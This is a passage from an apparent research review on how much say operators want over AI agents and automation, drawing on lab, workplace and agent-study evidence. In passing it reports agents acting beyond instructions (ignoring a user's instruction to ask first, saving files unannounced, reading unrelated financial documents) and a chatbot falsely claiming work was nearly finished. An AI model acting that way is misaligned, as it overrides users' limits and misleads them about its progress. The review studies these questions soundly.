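Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990), in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, separated these explanations by varying when people could speak. Students did a task for which the experimenter set a goal. Some could give their opinion before the decision, some only afterwards, when it could no longer change the goal, and some not at all. Students who spoke beforehand judged the procedure fairest. Those who spoke afterwards still thought it fairer than those who had no chance to speak, so the opportunity to influence the goal was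 not the only thing that mattered.

People may think a procedure is fairer when they can speak, even if they don't. In *Action or opportunity*, a laboratory experiment with 100 undergraduates, having the opportunity to speak predicted how fair they thought the procedure was, but actually speaking did not. A manager might similarly think better of an agent that lets her stop an email, even if she almost never does.

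Workplace evidence is less encouraging. *Testing a Model of Voice, Control, Procedural Justice, and Organizational Commitment* (Magner, Welker and Johnson, 1992) examined how organisations set budgets. In its model, voice could affect fairness directly or by giving people control over the outcome. The results counted against the idea that people value voice for its own sake. People who have to live with a budget may care more about its size than students care about a goal in a laboratory.

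These studies measured fairness, not trust, and people, not AI agents, made the decisions. A manager may not take an agent's question as a sign of respect. She would also use the agent for months, long enough to notice if her answers never changed anything. If she did, a question that makes a procedure feel fairer in a single session could start to annoy her.

Economists have measured the wish for control by looking at what people give up to keep it. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) had participants either make a decision themselves or leave it to someone else. Later they asked the same people to value gambles with matching payoffs but no decision attached. Most participants had kept the decision even though they valued the gamble that matched their own decision less than the one that matched leaving it to someone else, so they must have valued deciding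 in itself.

In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) measured the monetary value of this preference. Participants could bet either on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. They also estimated each person's chance of answering correctly, which showed which bet they expected to pay more. If they had cared only about money, they would have bet on themselves in 56.4 percent of decisions, but they did so in 64.9 percent. The average participant gave up 8 to 15 percent of expected earnings to keep control.

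Overconfidence can't explain this gap, because the calculation uses the participants' own estimates, however inflated. Operators who trust themselves more than a system have been found to prefer manual control, but some operators may also want to do the work even when they know the system is better.

The premium depends on the alternative. Estache, Foucart and Georgalos (2024) found it again when another person's choice was certain to take effect, but not when a random draw decided whose choice counted. They concluded that such a draw need not make people feel a loss of autonomy. Some chance of getting their way may therefore satisfy much of people's wish for control, though none of these experiments involved an AI agent.

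People who want control won't necessarily prefer an agent that asks. The participants paid to rely on themselves, whereas a manager who approves a draft still relies on the agent to write it. If she wants to write it herself, an approval button won't satisfy her. And if she would give up 10 percent of the benefit to keep control, she may be content to use the agent a little less than its performance warrants.

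Another possible explanation is reactance, the psychological term for the urge to win back a freedom that someone has taken away or threatened. Adam and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating autonomy and control in human-AI delegation*, compared delegation started by the user with delegation started by the system. According to a summary by Pochampally and colleagues, users felt more in control and more satisfied when they started it themselves, while delegation started by the system could provoke reactance. An agent that decides for itself to answer a supplier has started the delegation, even if its manager would gladly have handed over the job.

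Reactance and the wish for control could both lead an operator to restrict an agent without any loss of trust. The manager might think the agent writes excellent emails, expect it to keep doing so, and still withdraw its permission to send them because that decision is hers. Researchers who measured only trust would then miss the effect of exclusion and might wrongly conclude that she would keep using the agent.

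So far, the agent studies show only that people say they trust an agent less when it acts without asking after a user told it to ask, and that they want a say before it sends something they can't take back. It is unknown how much of this comes from exclusion alone, because one study combined exclusion with disobedience and the other had no comparison agent that asked first. Neither study followed people over time to see whether they disabled or ignored an agent they had come to trust less, so evidence about that has to come from what people did at work.

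## What people did at work when a system decided without them

A manager who trusts her agent less may still use it because the work has to get done. To find out whether people stop using systems that leave them out, we need records of what they did. The best records come from workplaces where people had worked with a system for months or years. None of the researchers there ran the ideal test, in which a system consults some workers and leaves out others, so in each case we have to ask whether exclusion is a better explanation for what people did than errors, extra work or poor understanding.

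| Workplace | What the system did | What people could control | How researchers measured their response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch offices | Raised and lowered the blinds | Move the blinds themselves, or switch the automatic mode off | Records of blind movements over five months |
| British rail control rooms | Set routes for trains | Set a route first, block the system from a stretch of track, or switch it off | Observers noted what each person was doing every five seconds |
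| A car-parts retailer | Made stocking decisions | Override them | Profit, in a field experiment |
| An American hospital | Gave radiologists a second opinion | The whole diagnosis | Ten months of observation, plus interviews |
| Criminal courts | Scored the risk that a defendant would reoffend or miss a court date | The decision itself | Fieldwork among legal professionals |

Only the blinds and the rail system acted without waiting for anyone. The radiologists and judges made every decision themselves, so if they ignored the software, being left out of decisions wasn't the reason.

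### Switching off the blinds

Meerbeek, te Kulve and colleagues (2014), in *Building automation and perceived control*, followed 40 offices with motorised exterior blinds. In most of the offices, the occupants had switched the automatic mode off permanently, although they could have left it on and corrected the blinds whenever they disagreed.

The blinds moved 3,433 times during the study, and occupants started 73.6 percent of the movements. That percentage doesn't measure how often people overruled the automation, because occupants had to start every movement where the automatic mode was off. It would be high even if nobody who left the mode on ever touched the blinds.

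The automation moved the blinds without asking anyone, which could explain why so many people switched it off. They could also have switched it off because it made mistakes. Occupants lowered the blinds more when the sun shone for longer, but the correlation was only 0.354, so sunshine accounted for about an eighth of the variation. A controller that went by the weather alone would often have moved the blinds when the occupants saw no need.

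Doing without the automation also took them little effort. The blinds in an average office moved 0.86 times a day, so someone who switched to manual had to press a button about once a day. Even mild annoyance with the automation could be enough to make them switch.

Occupants who used the manual mode rated their comfort slightly lower than those who kept the automatic mode. They may have given up some comfort to stay in control, as people in the control-premium experiment gave up money. But the occupants chose their own mode, so those who switched the automation off may instead have had the rooms that were hardest to keep comfortable.

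Whether this was disuse depends on whose goals count. *Impact of blinds usage on energy consumption* (2014) used the records from these offices to simulate heating and cooling. In the simulation, average consumption was about three times as high for manual users as for those who kept the automatic mode (2,573 against 871, in the paper's unit of watts per day). The building's owner would call that disuse, but an occupant who wants to see out of the window and doesn't pay the heating bill might reasonably disagree.

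*Our Inherent Desire for Control* comes closer to isolating the effect of control by comparing two prototype office rooms. Occupants of one could open the window and adjust the shading, while the other was fully automated. The results agreed with earlier findings that people are more satisfied where they keep manual control. They also suggested that people with less control become more conscious of their surroundings. If so, exclusion may worsen the effect of errors, because someone who can't adjust the blinds may notice more often when they are set wrong. The study measured satisfaction and comfort, though, and the fully automated room removed control that the Dutch office workers always had.

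### Getting ahead of the automation

Rail signallers decide which track each train takes and which train goes first. On parts of the British network, a system called Automatic Route Setting (ARS) has made most of these decisions for decades, using the timetable. It doesn't show which route it is about to set, so signallers have to judge from experience when to step in.

Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, watched 21 rail signallers, all with at least five years' experience of automatic route setting (ARS), in 24 sessions of 90 minutes. The signaller chose not to use ARS in only one session. Earlier research had also found that signallers rarely turned it off completely, and generally only during extreme disruption. More often they left it running and set a route before it could, or blocked it from one section of track. These interventions took up 9 percent of their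 time on average, ranging from 1 to 19 percent.

Each signaller also filled in a questionnaire about ARS at the end of a session. Balfe and colleagues compared the signallers who had intervened least with those who had intervened most, allowing for differences between workstations. The low interveners trusted ARS more. They were also more likely to say they understood how it worked and why it made its decisions, and less likely to call it unpredictable. The two groups did not differ in how competent they thought it was. Reported trust was therefore related to behaviour in this study, unlike in Ranes and colleagues' tests of military aviators.

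ARS set routes without asking any of the signallers, so being left out can't explain the difference between the two groups. How well they understood ARS explains it better, because a signaller who can predict what ARS will do loses little by not being told.

Signallers also put up with ARS even though most of them considered it less competent than themselves. They agreed that it performed well when trains ran normally, but strongly disagreed that it did during disruption. Switching it off in a crisis therefore looks like good judgement, and leaving it on the rest of the time suggests that they still found it useful.

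Balfe and colleagues class the smaller interventions as disuse, which their evidence doesn't establish. A signaller who sees a delay developing and sets a better route first may be relying on ARS as much as its performance justifies. The observers recorded how much time people spent intervening, but not whether the trains ran better.

The link with understanding is also less secure than the paper's title suggests. The study compared only eight low interveners with five high ones. With 19 statements and three kinds of activity, Balfe and colleagues could make 57 comparisons, of which about three would look significant by chance alone. Nine did, but answers to similar statements aren't independent of each other. Low interveners were more likely than high interveners to agree that ARS "gives explicit information on its intended actions", although it doesn't show the route it will set. Perhaps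 they knew how to query it from the keyboard, or people who like a system rate it generously on everything.

Intervening often could also keep a signaller's understanding poor, because someone who always sets the route first never finds out what ARS would have done. The amount of intervention isn't a fixed trait either, since one signaller worked at the same workstation on two smooth days and intervened far more on one than on the other.

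### Overriding a tool that is usually right

Unlike the blinds and rail studies, a field experiment at a car-parts retailer shows whether people's own decisions were better than the system's. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) tested what happened to profit when merchants could override a tool that made decisions from data. Firms usually allow overrides because a manager may know something that isn't in the data.

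Overall, the overrides significantly reduced profit. But when Kesavan and Kushwaha divided the products by stage of life, they found that merchants did better than the tool on products with growing sales and worse on mature and declining ones. One plausible reason is that newer products have a short sales history, so the tool has less data and the merchant's knowledge adds more.

Overriding the system was therefore disuse for some products and sound judgement for others. A company that banned overrides because of the average result would lose the merchants' help with growing products.

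*Automation, Decision Making and Business to Business Pricing* also found that people were most useful where past data were a poor guide, in a field experiment on the prices salespeople quote to other businesses. An automated model usually earned higher profits, partly because it was consistent, but human judgement did better for uncommon products and unfamiliar clients.

Average profit can also understate the value of overrides, because the worst failures are rare. *Believing in Analytics*, by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, describes one case in which automatic pricing led to a $23 million textbook and another in which it priced thousands of products at a penny, costing many small vendors up to £100,000. A merchant who loses money by overriding too often on ordinary days could earn it all back by stopping one such mistake, but a short experiment might never include a day when one occurs.

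The retail experiment measured the losses from overriding the system, but not why merchants did it. They can't have been objecting to having no say, because the final decision was theirs. Like the students who under-used an accurate inspection aid, they sometimes made results worse when they had control.

### Ignoring a second opinion

People can also ignore a system while appearing to use it. For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) spent more than 500 hours with 40 radiologists in three departments of an American teaching hospital and documented over 1,000 diagnoses. Each department had an AI tool for one task, which was finding lung cancer, finding breast cancer, or estimating a child's age from the bones of the hand. Radiologists had to form their own opinion first and then look at the AI's.

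All three tools used neural networks, had performed well in published studies, and didn't explain their results. In every department, the AI's results differed from the radiologist's judgment in most cases. All the radiologists opened the results, so a log of clicks would have shown all three departments using AI. But only the lung radiologists regularly took the results into account, while the other two departments mostly ignored them.

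When the lung tool marked a spot that a radiologist had passed over, she went back to it, zooming in, scrolling through neighbouring slices of the scan, changing the contrast and looking at older images. One radiologist who got three unexpected marks accepted two and rejected the third. Another, whose results failed to load, messaged a technician, then phoned, and reluctantly finished her report without them. Lebovitz and colleagues call this checking *AI interrogation practices*, the ways experts relate the AI's answer to what they already know.

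The breast radiologists each saw more than 100 patients on a typical day and spent less than three minutes on a case. Their tool often marked tissue they had already judged normal. After years of this, they had decided its marks weren't worth the time and dismissed most of them after a quick look. The tool's errors, or what the radiologists took to be errors, and the extra work it created are enough to explain why they dismissed its marks.

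Poor understanding is a better explanation for what happened in the bone-age department. Radiologists there compared a single X-ray with a book of standard images, one for each year of age. The tool gave ages such as "6 years 4 months", but they couldn't tell how it had arrived at them. When they disagreed with it, they could only look at the same pictures again, and they rarely changed their minds. The underlying software could have mapped the areas that most affected each result, but the hospital had not installed that feature.

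The radiologists already had full control over the diagnosis, so exclusion doesn't explain any of this, and an approval button would have added nothing. They lacked a way to question the tools' results and, in the breast department, the time to do it. The tools also produced a result for every case, whereas radiologists consulted a colleague only when they were in doubt.

We can't tell whether the two departments were right to ignore their tools. In one case, a breast radiologist called a patient back because of an area that the AI had not marked, and a week later a colleague judged the area benign. The patient might have avoided the extra tests if the first radiologist had relied on the AI. But Lebovitz and colleagues had no long-term health records to show whether the AI was right, in this case or in general.

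### Authority and accountability

Professionals have reason to be careful with software when they are responsible for the decision. One radiologist pointed out that she was still responsible, and asked, "How can you trust the machine that much?" She worked in the lung department, where radiologists used the AI most. They were also under pressure to work quickly, but they thought the tool's results were worth the extra time to check, and their scans gave them plenty of detail to check the results against. The breast radiologists took their responsibility just as seriously, but they didn't think their own tool's marks justified the time.

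Responsibility can also make people accept one kind of advice and refuse another. A breast radiologist explained that once she was worried about an area, she couldn't cancel the biopsy just because the AI had classified the area as normal. An unnecessary biopsy makes the patient suffer, but a missed cancer may kill them. She might not do less than her own judgement called for, even if the tool were very accurate.

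Courts give professionals still more freedom to ignore software. Many use risk scores, calculated from a defendant's criminal history and other facts, to help decide whom to release before trial. Supporters hope the scores will reduce jail crowding by identifying people who could safely go home. *Algorithms in practice* (Christin, 2017) reports fieldwork in criminal justice and web journalism, which found a gap in both fields between what the algorithms were meant to do and what they did. Legal professionals limited the software's influence by dragging their feet, gaming it or criticising it openly.

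In its coverage of this research, Stanford News (2017) reported that many judges and prosecutors didn't use the scores at all. One reason for suspicion was that for-profit companies make some of the tools. In Lee and See's terms, this is a doubt about purpose, and better accuracy alone wouldn't remove it.

Web journalists also kept some distance from statistics about their readers. One found the statistics stressful and tried not to get too caught up in them. Such statistics don't determine whether an article is published, so people can evidently avoid a system even when it takes no decision away from them.

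A judge may have more to lose than a journalist. According to *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a score that misrepresents a risk can undermine both its own legitimacy and that of the official who relied on it. If a released defendant goes on to commit a crime, the judge has to defend the release, so she might be reluctant to rely even on a score that is right on average. Christin's fieldwork shows how professionals resist, but not how often, or whether their decisions are better than the ones the scores would have supported.

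Authority also affects how people resist. A judge can disregard a score without changing a setting or asking permission. A signaller has to keep trains moving, so he leaves the automation on and acts before it does where he thinks he can do better. An office worker can operate her own blinds, so she switches the automation off. Someone studying AI agents should expect the same variety. An employee whose company requires her to use an agent might leave it on but stop reading what it writes.

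Lebovitz and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that professionals might examine AI results more closely if a regulator made them explain why they had overruled one. Such a requirement could just as easily teach people to accept the AI's answer to avoid the paperwork.

### People who keep using the system anyway

The signallers worked for years with a system that neither consulted them nor announced its plans, and almost all of them left it on. This is strong evidence that exclusion doesn't usually drive people away. They could still act before the system did, which may be why they tolerated it, but we can't tell without a comparison group that lacked this power.

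Some professionals rely on AI too much, even though the decision is theirs. *Does AI Crowd Out Context* studied radiologists who saw an AI's prediction together with the patient's clinical history. They paid less attention to the history and stayed closer to the prediction. Some of this is rational, because other evidence should count for less when the AI makes the image more informative. But the history lost about 2.6 times as much of its value as that would justify, and this happened in all but the most skilled groups. Radiologists therefore have no general tendency to reject AI, and a hospital that worried only about disuse could make overreliance worse.

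People may also keep using a system they don't trust. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits to homes and offices. One business owner asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It told her several times that the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She made the presentation herself and kept using the chatbot because she felt it had helped her so much with other things. A medical student said, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place," after a chatbot gave investment advice that included a made-up figure.

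Beacock and colleagues define *agency* as the ability to take meaningful action to shape the world, and explicitly distinguish it from a feeling of control over the technology. Their study is therefore not evidence that a sense of control keeps people using AI. A person could feel more capable thanks to an agent that never asked her anything. The users in the study also seldom faced a decision made without them, because chatbots mostly answer when someone writes to them.

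The study also can't show who stops using AI, because Beacock and colleagues recruited people who used chatbots every day, which left out anyone who had given up after a bad experience. They relied largely on people's own reports of their use, and collected the data between April and June 2025, when chatbots were less capable and acted on their own less often than they do now. Several of the researchers worked at Google, which makes a chatbot. The interviews do establish that some people know a system is unreliable, say so, and use it anyway.

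Most measurements of how people behave with agents that act come from the laboratory. In *Delegating or Doing* (Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues, 2026), 73 undergraduates managed posts and user accounts on a test website. Fifty had an AI assistant that could make the changes for them. Half of these were free to use it or not, and the other half were told to rely on it as much as possible. The website logged every request. Differences between people accounted for about half of the variation in how much they used the assistant, while the type of task made no significant difference. Students did not systematically avoid handing over deletions, even though a deletion is harder to undo than a search.

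This seems to conflict with the OpenClaw study, where students strongly wanted the agent to ask before it emailed a professor. But Dizon's students deleted records from a test site, so a mistake wouldn't have embarrassed anyone. They also started each action themselves, and the site then usually took them to a page that showed the result. Dizon's experiment shows that people differ widely in how much they delegate, as the signallers differed in how much they intervened, but it doesn't show how people would react if the assistant acted on its own.

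Researchers do not yet know whether people's sense of control over an agent predicts whether they keep using it. To find out, they would have to measure how much control people felt they had, then record who kept using the agent and who quit. An employer could get much of the data from its own records of what the agent did just before people withdrew a permission and whether they later restored it, but it would also have to ask people for their reasons.

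## Ways to give operators a say, and what each achieved

An operator can have a say before an agent starts work, while it is working or after it has finished, and the timing limits what she can change. Suppose the manager's agent shows her a plan: look up the missed delivery, email the supplier and move the date in the calendar. She can strike out the email, but she can't correct a wrong order number in it, because the agent hasn't written the email yet. She can correct the number if the agent shows her a draft, but if she first sees the email after it is sent, she can only write again and apologise.

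Most of the evidence comes from people who made forecasts with a computer's help or ran errands through a simulated assistant. The forecasting experiments recorded whether people chose to use the system and how accurate the forecasts were. The main assistant experiment recorded only the results, because participants had no way to stop using the assistant.

### Changing the output

The clearest evidence that people use a system more when they have a say in it comes from forecasting. People often stop using a forecasting algorithm once they know it makes mistakes, even if their own are bigger, a tendency called *algorithm aversion*. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could correct it.

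Participants used nine facts about each of the real high-school students in the study to predict the student's percentile rank on a maths test. A student at the 70th percentile did better than 70 percent of the others. A statistical model could make the predictions instead, and the researchers told participants that it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Before they began, participants chose whether their bonus would depend on their own predictions or on the model's.

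The first experiment had 288 participants in a university laboratory. Among those who had to use the model's predictions unchanged or not use the model at all, 32 percent chose the model. The share was 76 percent among those who could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, and 73 percent among those who could replace 10 of the 20 predictions with any number they liked.

A second experiment, with 816 people online, varied how far participants could move each prediction.

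| Permitted change | Share who chose the model | Average change they made |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | None |
| Up to 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.33 |
| Up to 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.61 |
| Up to 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.00 |

The three groups that could make changes chose the model about equally often. All three earned more and made smaller errors than the group that could not make any.

Letting people move predictions by two percentiles worked about as well as letting them move predictions by ten, and the bonus doesn't explain why. It started at 50 cents and fell by 10 cents for every five percentiles of average error, so moving every prediction by two percentiles could raise it by 10 cents at most. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the outcome, but not necessarily a lot. Participants' adjustments fit this conclusion. Those who could move predictions by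 10 percentiles moved them by 5 on average, so we might expect people with a limit of 5 to use all of it, but they used about half.

Part of the effect may come from a quick judgement that more options must be better, which the experiment can't separate from a wish for control. Anyone who likes the model as it is can leave its predictions alone, so a model that people can change is at least as good an option as one they can't. Participants also chose before they had predicted anything, and may not have worked out how little a change of two percentiles would help them.

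Letting people adjust predictions also made them more willing to use another person's. In a further experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some participants the predictions of another person instead of the model's. Permission to change the predictions by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who chose the other person's from 21 to 41 percent, and the share who chose the model's from 46 to 69 percent. Participants trusted the model more than the other person, but the permission increased the use of both by about the same amount.

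### Whether the effect lasts

A third experiment came closer to the situation of operators, who have to decide whether to keep a system after seeing it fail. Dietvorst and colleagues randomly assigned 818 people to use the model's predictions unchanged, to change them by up to 10 percentiles, or to change them freely. After ten predictions, participants learned their average error and then chose a method for ten more.

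People who had been able to make changes were more satisfied with their method, and limiting the changes did not affect their satisfaction. More than 80 percent of each group kept using the model in some way, even after learning how far off it had been.

Some of them also gave up their say. Of those who could change the model's predictions in the first round, 30 percent chose to use its predictions unchanged in the second, compared with 12 percent of those who could not. This suggests that operators might need a say mainly at the start, which would be useful to employers. But the people who had to take the model's predictions made none of their own in the first round, so they got no feedback on how well they would have done, which may have left them with too much faith in their own judgement.

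The session covered only twenty predictions. An operator who works with an agent for a year will see many more mistakes and may tire of making corrections.

### How much harm corrections can do

Participants' corrections did not make the model noticeably better. Results improved because more people used it. In the second round of the third experiment, the average errors were:

| Method | Average error, in percentiles |
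|---|---|
| Own predictions | 24.50 |
| Model, with unlimited changes | 20.25 |
| Model, unchanged | 18.20 |
| Model, with changes of up to 10 percentiles | 17.90 |

People chose their own method in this round, so the differences could partly reflect the kind of people who chose each method. But in the first round, where the researchers assigned the methods at random, people who could make unlimited changes also did worse than people who could make none.

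A rough calculation shows how much harm corrections can do before they cancel the benefit of greater use. It combines the errors in the table with the shares who chose the model in the second experiment. If people can't change the model, 47 percent use it, and the average error for everyone is

0.47 × 18.2 + 0.53 × 24.5 ≈ 21.5

If 70 percent use it because they can change it, the average error stays below 21.5 percentiles as long as the changed predictions are off by less than about 20.3. Predictions with limited changes were well below that threshold, but those with unlimited changes, at 20.25, were barely below it. A company that let its staff correct a tool without limits could therefore see them use it much more and gain almost no accuracy.

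People who could change the model's predictions without limit did better than this in the first experiment. One group saw each prediction before entering their own. Although they were free to ignore the model, they stayed within about 8 percentiles of it on average, and none of them had an average error above 28 percentiles. Showing people the model's prediction first seems to have been enough to prevent the worst guesses.

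Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that a tight limit has a drawback, because people sometimes know something important that the algorithm doesn't. The merchants at the car-parts retailer improved on their tool for products with growing sales, and a limit of a few percent might have removed most of that improvement. Someone who could change prices by only 2 percent also could have done little to correct the price of the $23 million textbook.

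A manager can't adjust an email by two percentiles, as she could a forecast, but her agent could give her similarly limited control. It could let her change the wording but not decide whether to send the email, or give her a fixed number of vetoes a week. We can't tell from the forecasting experiments whether she would accept this. If she objects to the agent writing to the supplier at all, being able to change the wording won't help.

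### Choosing what goes into the system

Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues (2021), in *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion*, repeated the test with 157 students at a German university, who forecast a share price ten times. Before starting, each student chose between their own forecasts and a computer's. When students couldn't change the computer's forecasts, 44 percent chose it. When they could move each forecast by up to €5, on a price that averaged €100, 69 percent did. The result is close to the original one, though the task and country were different. Students again left much of their allowance unused, moving the forecasts by €2.11 on average.

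Another group could influence the algorithm's input instead. Kawaguchi (2021) had already altered an algorithm's inputs in a field experiment with a retail business, and Gubaydullina and colleagues wanted to know whether influence over the input would reduce aversion as much as editing the output. The share price in their experiment depended on four factors and some random noise. Students who chose the computer could decide once, at the start, which of four settings to use for how strongly it took one factor, investor mood, into account.

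Of the people who could influence the process, 58 percent chose the computer, which was not significantly more than the 44 percent who chose it with no say. Gubaydullina and colleagues conclude that people want the final say over the result and that influence over the process isn't enough.

The experiment was too small to establish that. The published counts imply that a say over the input could have changed use by anything from a fall of 5 percentage points to a rise of 33, and that editing the output could have raised it by 7 to 43 points. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between the two groups, 69 against 58 percent, about a quarter of the time.

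The say over the input was also weak. According to the instructions, investors' mood had only a medium influence on the price, while the other three factors had a strong influence. Students who picked a setting could not later change a forecast that looked wrong, whereas those who could edit the output had ten chances to step in. Operators who write an agent's rules in advance are in a similar position to the students who picked a setting, since they must foresee the cases they will care about.

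Letting students choose the input did not make the computer's forecasts less accurate. Its average error was €13.40 when students left it alone, €13.52 when they edited its forecasts and €13.30 when they chose a setting. Students who relied on themselves were off by €18.28. Making one decision at the start also takes less work than making ten corrections. If a larger study confirmed the rise from 44 to 58 percent, letting operators choose the input could be better than letting them edit the forecasts.

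Students with no say earned €9.42 on average, those who could choose a setting earned €9.60, and those who could edit the forecasts earned €9.68. Use differed much more between the groups than pay, which differed by at most 26 cents, partly because everyone received €4 just for taking part.

Gubaydullina and colleagues describe the choice of setting as a part in the algorithm's design, but it gave the students much less say than mill workers might want before their employer installs a controller. Someone else had already decided what the computer should do and whether the students needed it, and the students could only choose a setting. A company that wanted to involve its staff in designing an agent would have to ask them much earlier, while they could still say they would prefer no agent for the job.

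The paper also suggests that researchers might try giving people only the illusion of control, which could reduce aversion without making forecasts worse. The idea is attractive given the finding that two percentiles work about as well as ten, but it would be a bad arrangement for an operator, who answers for the results. A control that does nothing would leave her responsible for decisions she wrongly believed she could change, and she might find out that it does nothing.

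### Editing an agent's plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied what happens when people have a say over an agent's series of actions, rather than over the number a forecasting system produces. The agent first wrote a plan in numbered steps, then turned each step into one action, such as a payment or a booking, in a simulated environment. The 248 participants, recruited online, used it for six everyday tasks.

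He et al. randomly assigned participants to four groups. The first left everything to the agent. The second could edit the agent's plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps. The third had to approve or correct each action during the task. The fourth did both. The table shows the share of tasks with a correct result.

| Task | Agent alone | Edits the plan | Approves each action | Does both |
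|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency exchanges | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card debt | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book a television repair | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Set and change alarms | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Editing the plan helped with the currency exchanges. The agent's plan put both exchanges into one step, but the agent carried out only one action per step, so it always missed one. Participants could fix this by splitting the step, which the tutorial had covered. About one in nine of those who could edit the plan got the right result.

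On the alarm task, where the agent's plan was already correct, letting participants edit it made them significantly less likely to get the right result. Across all six tasks, the researchers rated the plans slightly lower when participants could edit them (3.6 and 3.7 out of 5, compared with 3.8).

This average depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Three of the six plans started with a perfect score, so participants' edits could not improve their ratings. Participants might have raised the average if the plans had been worse to begin with. The agent also ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is much weaker than the models current agents use. A better agent would presumably make fewer mistakes for users to fix, and users would more often risk making a good plan worse, though the remaining mistakes might matter more.

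Most participants couldn't tell a flawed plan from a sound one. On each of the three tasks with a flawed plan, 79 to 97 percent of participants in the groups that couldn't edit said they trusted it. Participants who could edit were no better at judging the plans. The plans were tidy and covered most of what the task required, and one participant reported leaving most of them alone because "they looked fine". The same participant suggested trying a plan out, watching what happened and then revising it.

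Editing did not make people trust the agent more, either. In the study by He and colleagues, the four groups' answers to a trust questionnaire at the end did not differ significantly. Participants who could edit the plans were less confident in them and found the work more mentally demanding, more rushed and more frustrating. Some of their lower confidence was justified, because their plans were slightly worse.

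This result is evidence against the simple claim that people trust an agent more whenever they have a say. But every participant knew that the agent was acting in a simulation and that no real money was involved, so people who had no say over a credit card payment may not have felt left out. Editing also changed the quality of the work, which makes its direct effect on trust hard to isolate.

### Approving each action

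Participants who had a say during execution saw each action before the agent carried it out. They could approve it, explain what was wrong so that the agent tried again, or choose the action themselves and fill in the details. The agent therefore needed consent, level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, at every step.

Approving each action produced a significant gain in correct results on only one task, which involved a trip to Japan. The agent's plan was sound, but it often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Participants who approved each action got the right result in 22 or 23 percent of cases, compared with 3 or 6 percent for the others. Even so, more than three-quarters of them ended up with the wrong result, although they could check the itinerary against the original request.

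He and colleagues conclude that a say during execution brings more consistent benefits than a say in planning, but their results support this only weakly. Among participants who couldn't edit the plan, the average success rate was 53 percent with approval of each action and 54 percent without. Among those who could edit it, the rate was 56 percent with approval and 47 percent without. Approval may have let people undo some of the damage they had done in planning, but the difference in averages was not significant.

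Participants who approved each action but couldn't edit the plan never got the currency exchanges right. The missing exchange had no step for them to approve, and anyone who noticed the gap couldn't add one. Similarly, if an agent asks the manager to approve every email, she gets no chance to object to one it should have written but didn't.

Of the 124 participants who could step in during execution, 114 did so at least once. Before an action ran, participants chose their own action 445 times and explained the problem to the agent only 91 times. They may have found it quicker to do the job themselves, which gives them a lot of control but saves them little work. People who approved actions were also less confident in the outcome and reported that the tasks took more effort.

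Nobody in this experiment had a veto, which would let the agent go ahead unless the operator objected before a countdown ended. A veto avoids the wait for approval, but there is no reason to expect it to catch more mistakes than asking for consent, since an operator who doesn't read the itinerary will miss its errors either way.

A designer could also combine the two, giving the operator a veto over actions she can reverse and requiring her consent for those she can't. The answers of the students who used OpenClaw lend this some support, since they wanted the agent to ask before it emailed a professor but cared much less about being asked before it searched a folder. But these were only stated preferences, and none of the students tried an agent that worked this way.

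### Previews, activity logs and undo

At the end of their session, Pochampally and colleagues asked the same 20 students which safeguards they would like. Better previews got 15 votes, and stronger confirmation prompts and better security guarantees got 13 each. Students also agreed strongly that they would prefer to approve important actions (4.60 out of 5). In the survey from which the researchers chose their participants, however, only 5 percent of 64 students wanted full manual control. Forty-two percent were comfortable sharing control with an automated system, 33 percent preferred to do most of the work themselves with occasional help, and 6 percent wanted to delegate fully.

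Pochampally and colleagues propose a window that shows messages before the agent sends them, and a view of the changes it is about to make to a file. They did not build or test either. A preview gives the operator a say only if the agent waits for her answer or leaves her time to stop it; otherwise it only informs her.

They argue that asking before an action works better than checking afterwards, and cite research in which people without programming skills often missed serious flaws in analyses written by AI, even after being warned that AI makes mistakes. This is an odd argument for previews, because someone who misses a flaw in finished work will probably miss it in a draft too. But a preview lets her act on the flaws she notices while there is still time.

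An activity log records what the agent has done. A line in a log might have been enough for the schedule file that the agent saved without telling the student. Several students were also concerned that the agent had read unrelated financial documents while looking for a payment deadline. They could have learned this from a log, but only after it had happened. Pochampally and colleagues warn that people may ignore a log that records too much. The operator would then have been technically informed but may not know what the agent did.

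Showing the operator the result is another way to keep her informed. In the website experiment by Dizon and colleagues, the page that opened after a change let students check the change without relying on the assistant's account. Every student with an assistant had this feature, so the experiment can't show whether it made them more willing to delegate.

People may find it easier to say what is wrong once they can see a result. In a study by He and colleagues, participants could ask the agent to repeat an action after seeing how it had turned out. They gave the agent written feedback 163 times after seeing a result, compared with 91 times before an action ran. Repeating an action does no harm in a simulation, but one of the tasks was to pay $12,000 from a savings account towards a credit card debt, and a real agent that repeated it might pay twice.

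Undo gives the operator more say than a log because she can change the result, but only if she notices in time and the action can be reversed. It doesn't necessarily protect trust. Oh and colleagues' participants lost trust in the agent that ignored its user's instruction to ask, even though the user could delete the calendar entries. The schedule file caused no comparable drop, but in that case the student hadn't told the agent to ask. Undo might therefore replace consent for small, reversible actions that nobody has asked to approve. A study could test this by giving two groups the same agent and letting only one group undo its work.

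The table sets out the evidence for each form of involvement. "Use" means whether people chose the system or kept it.

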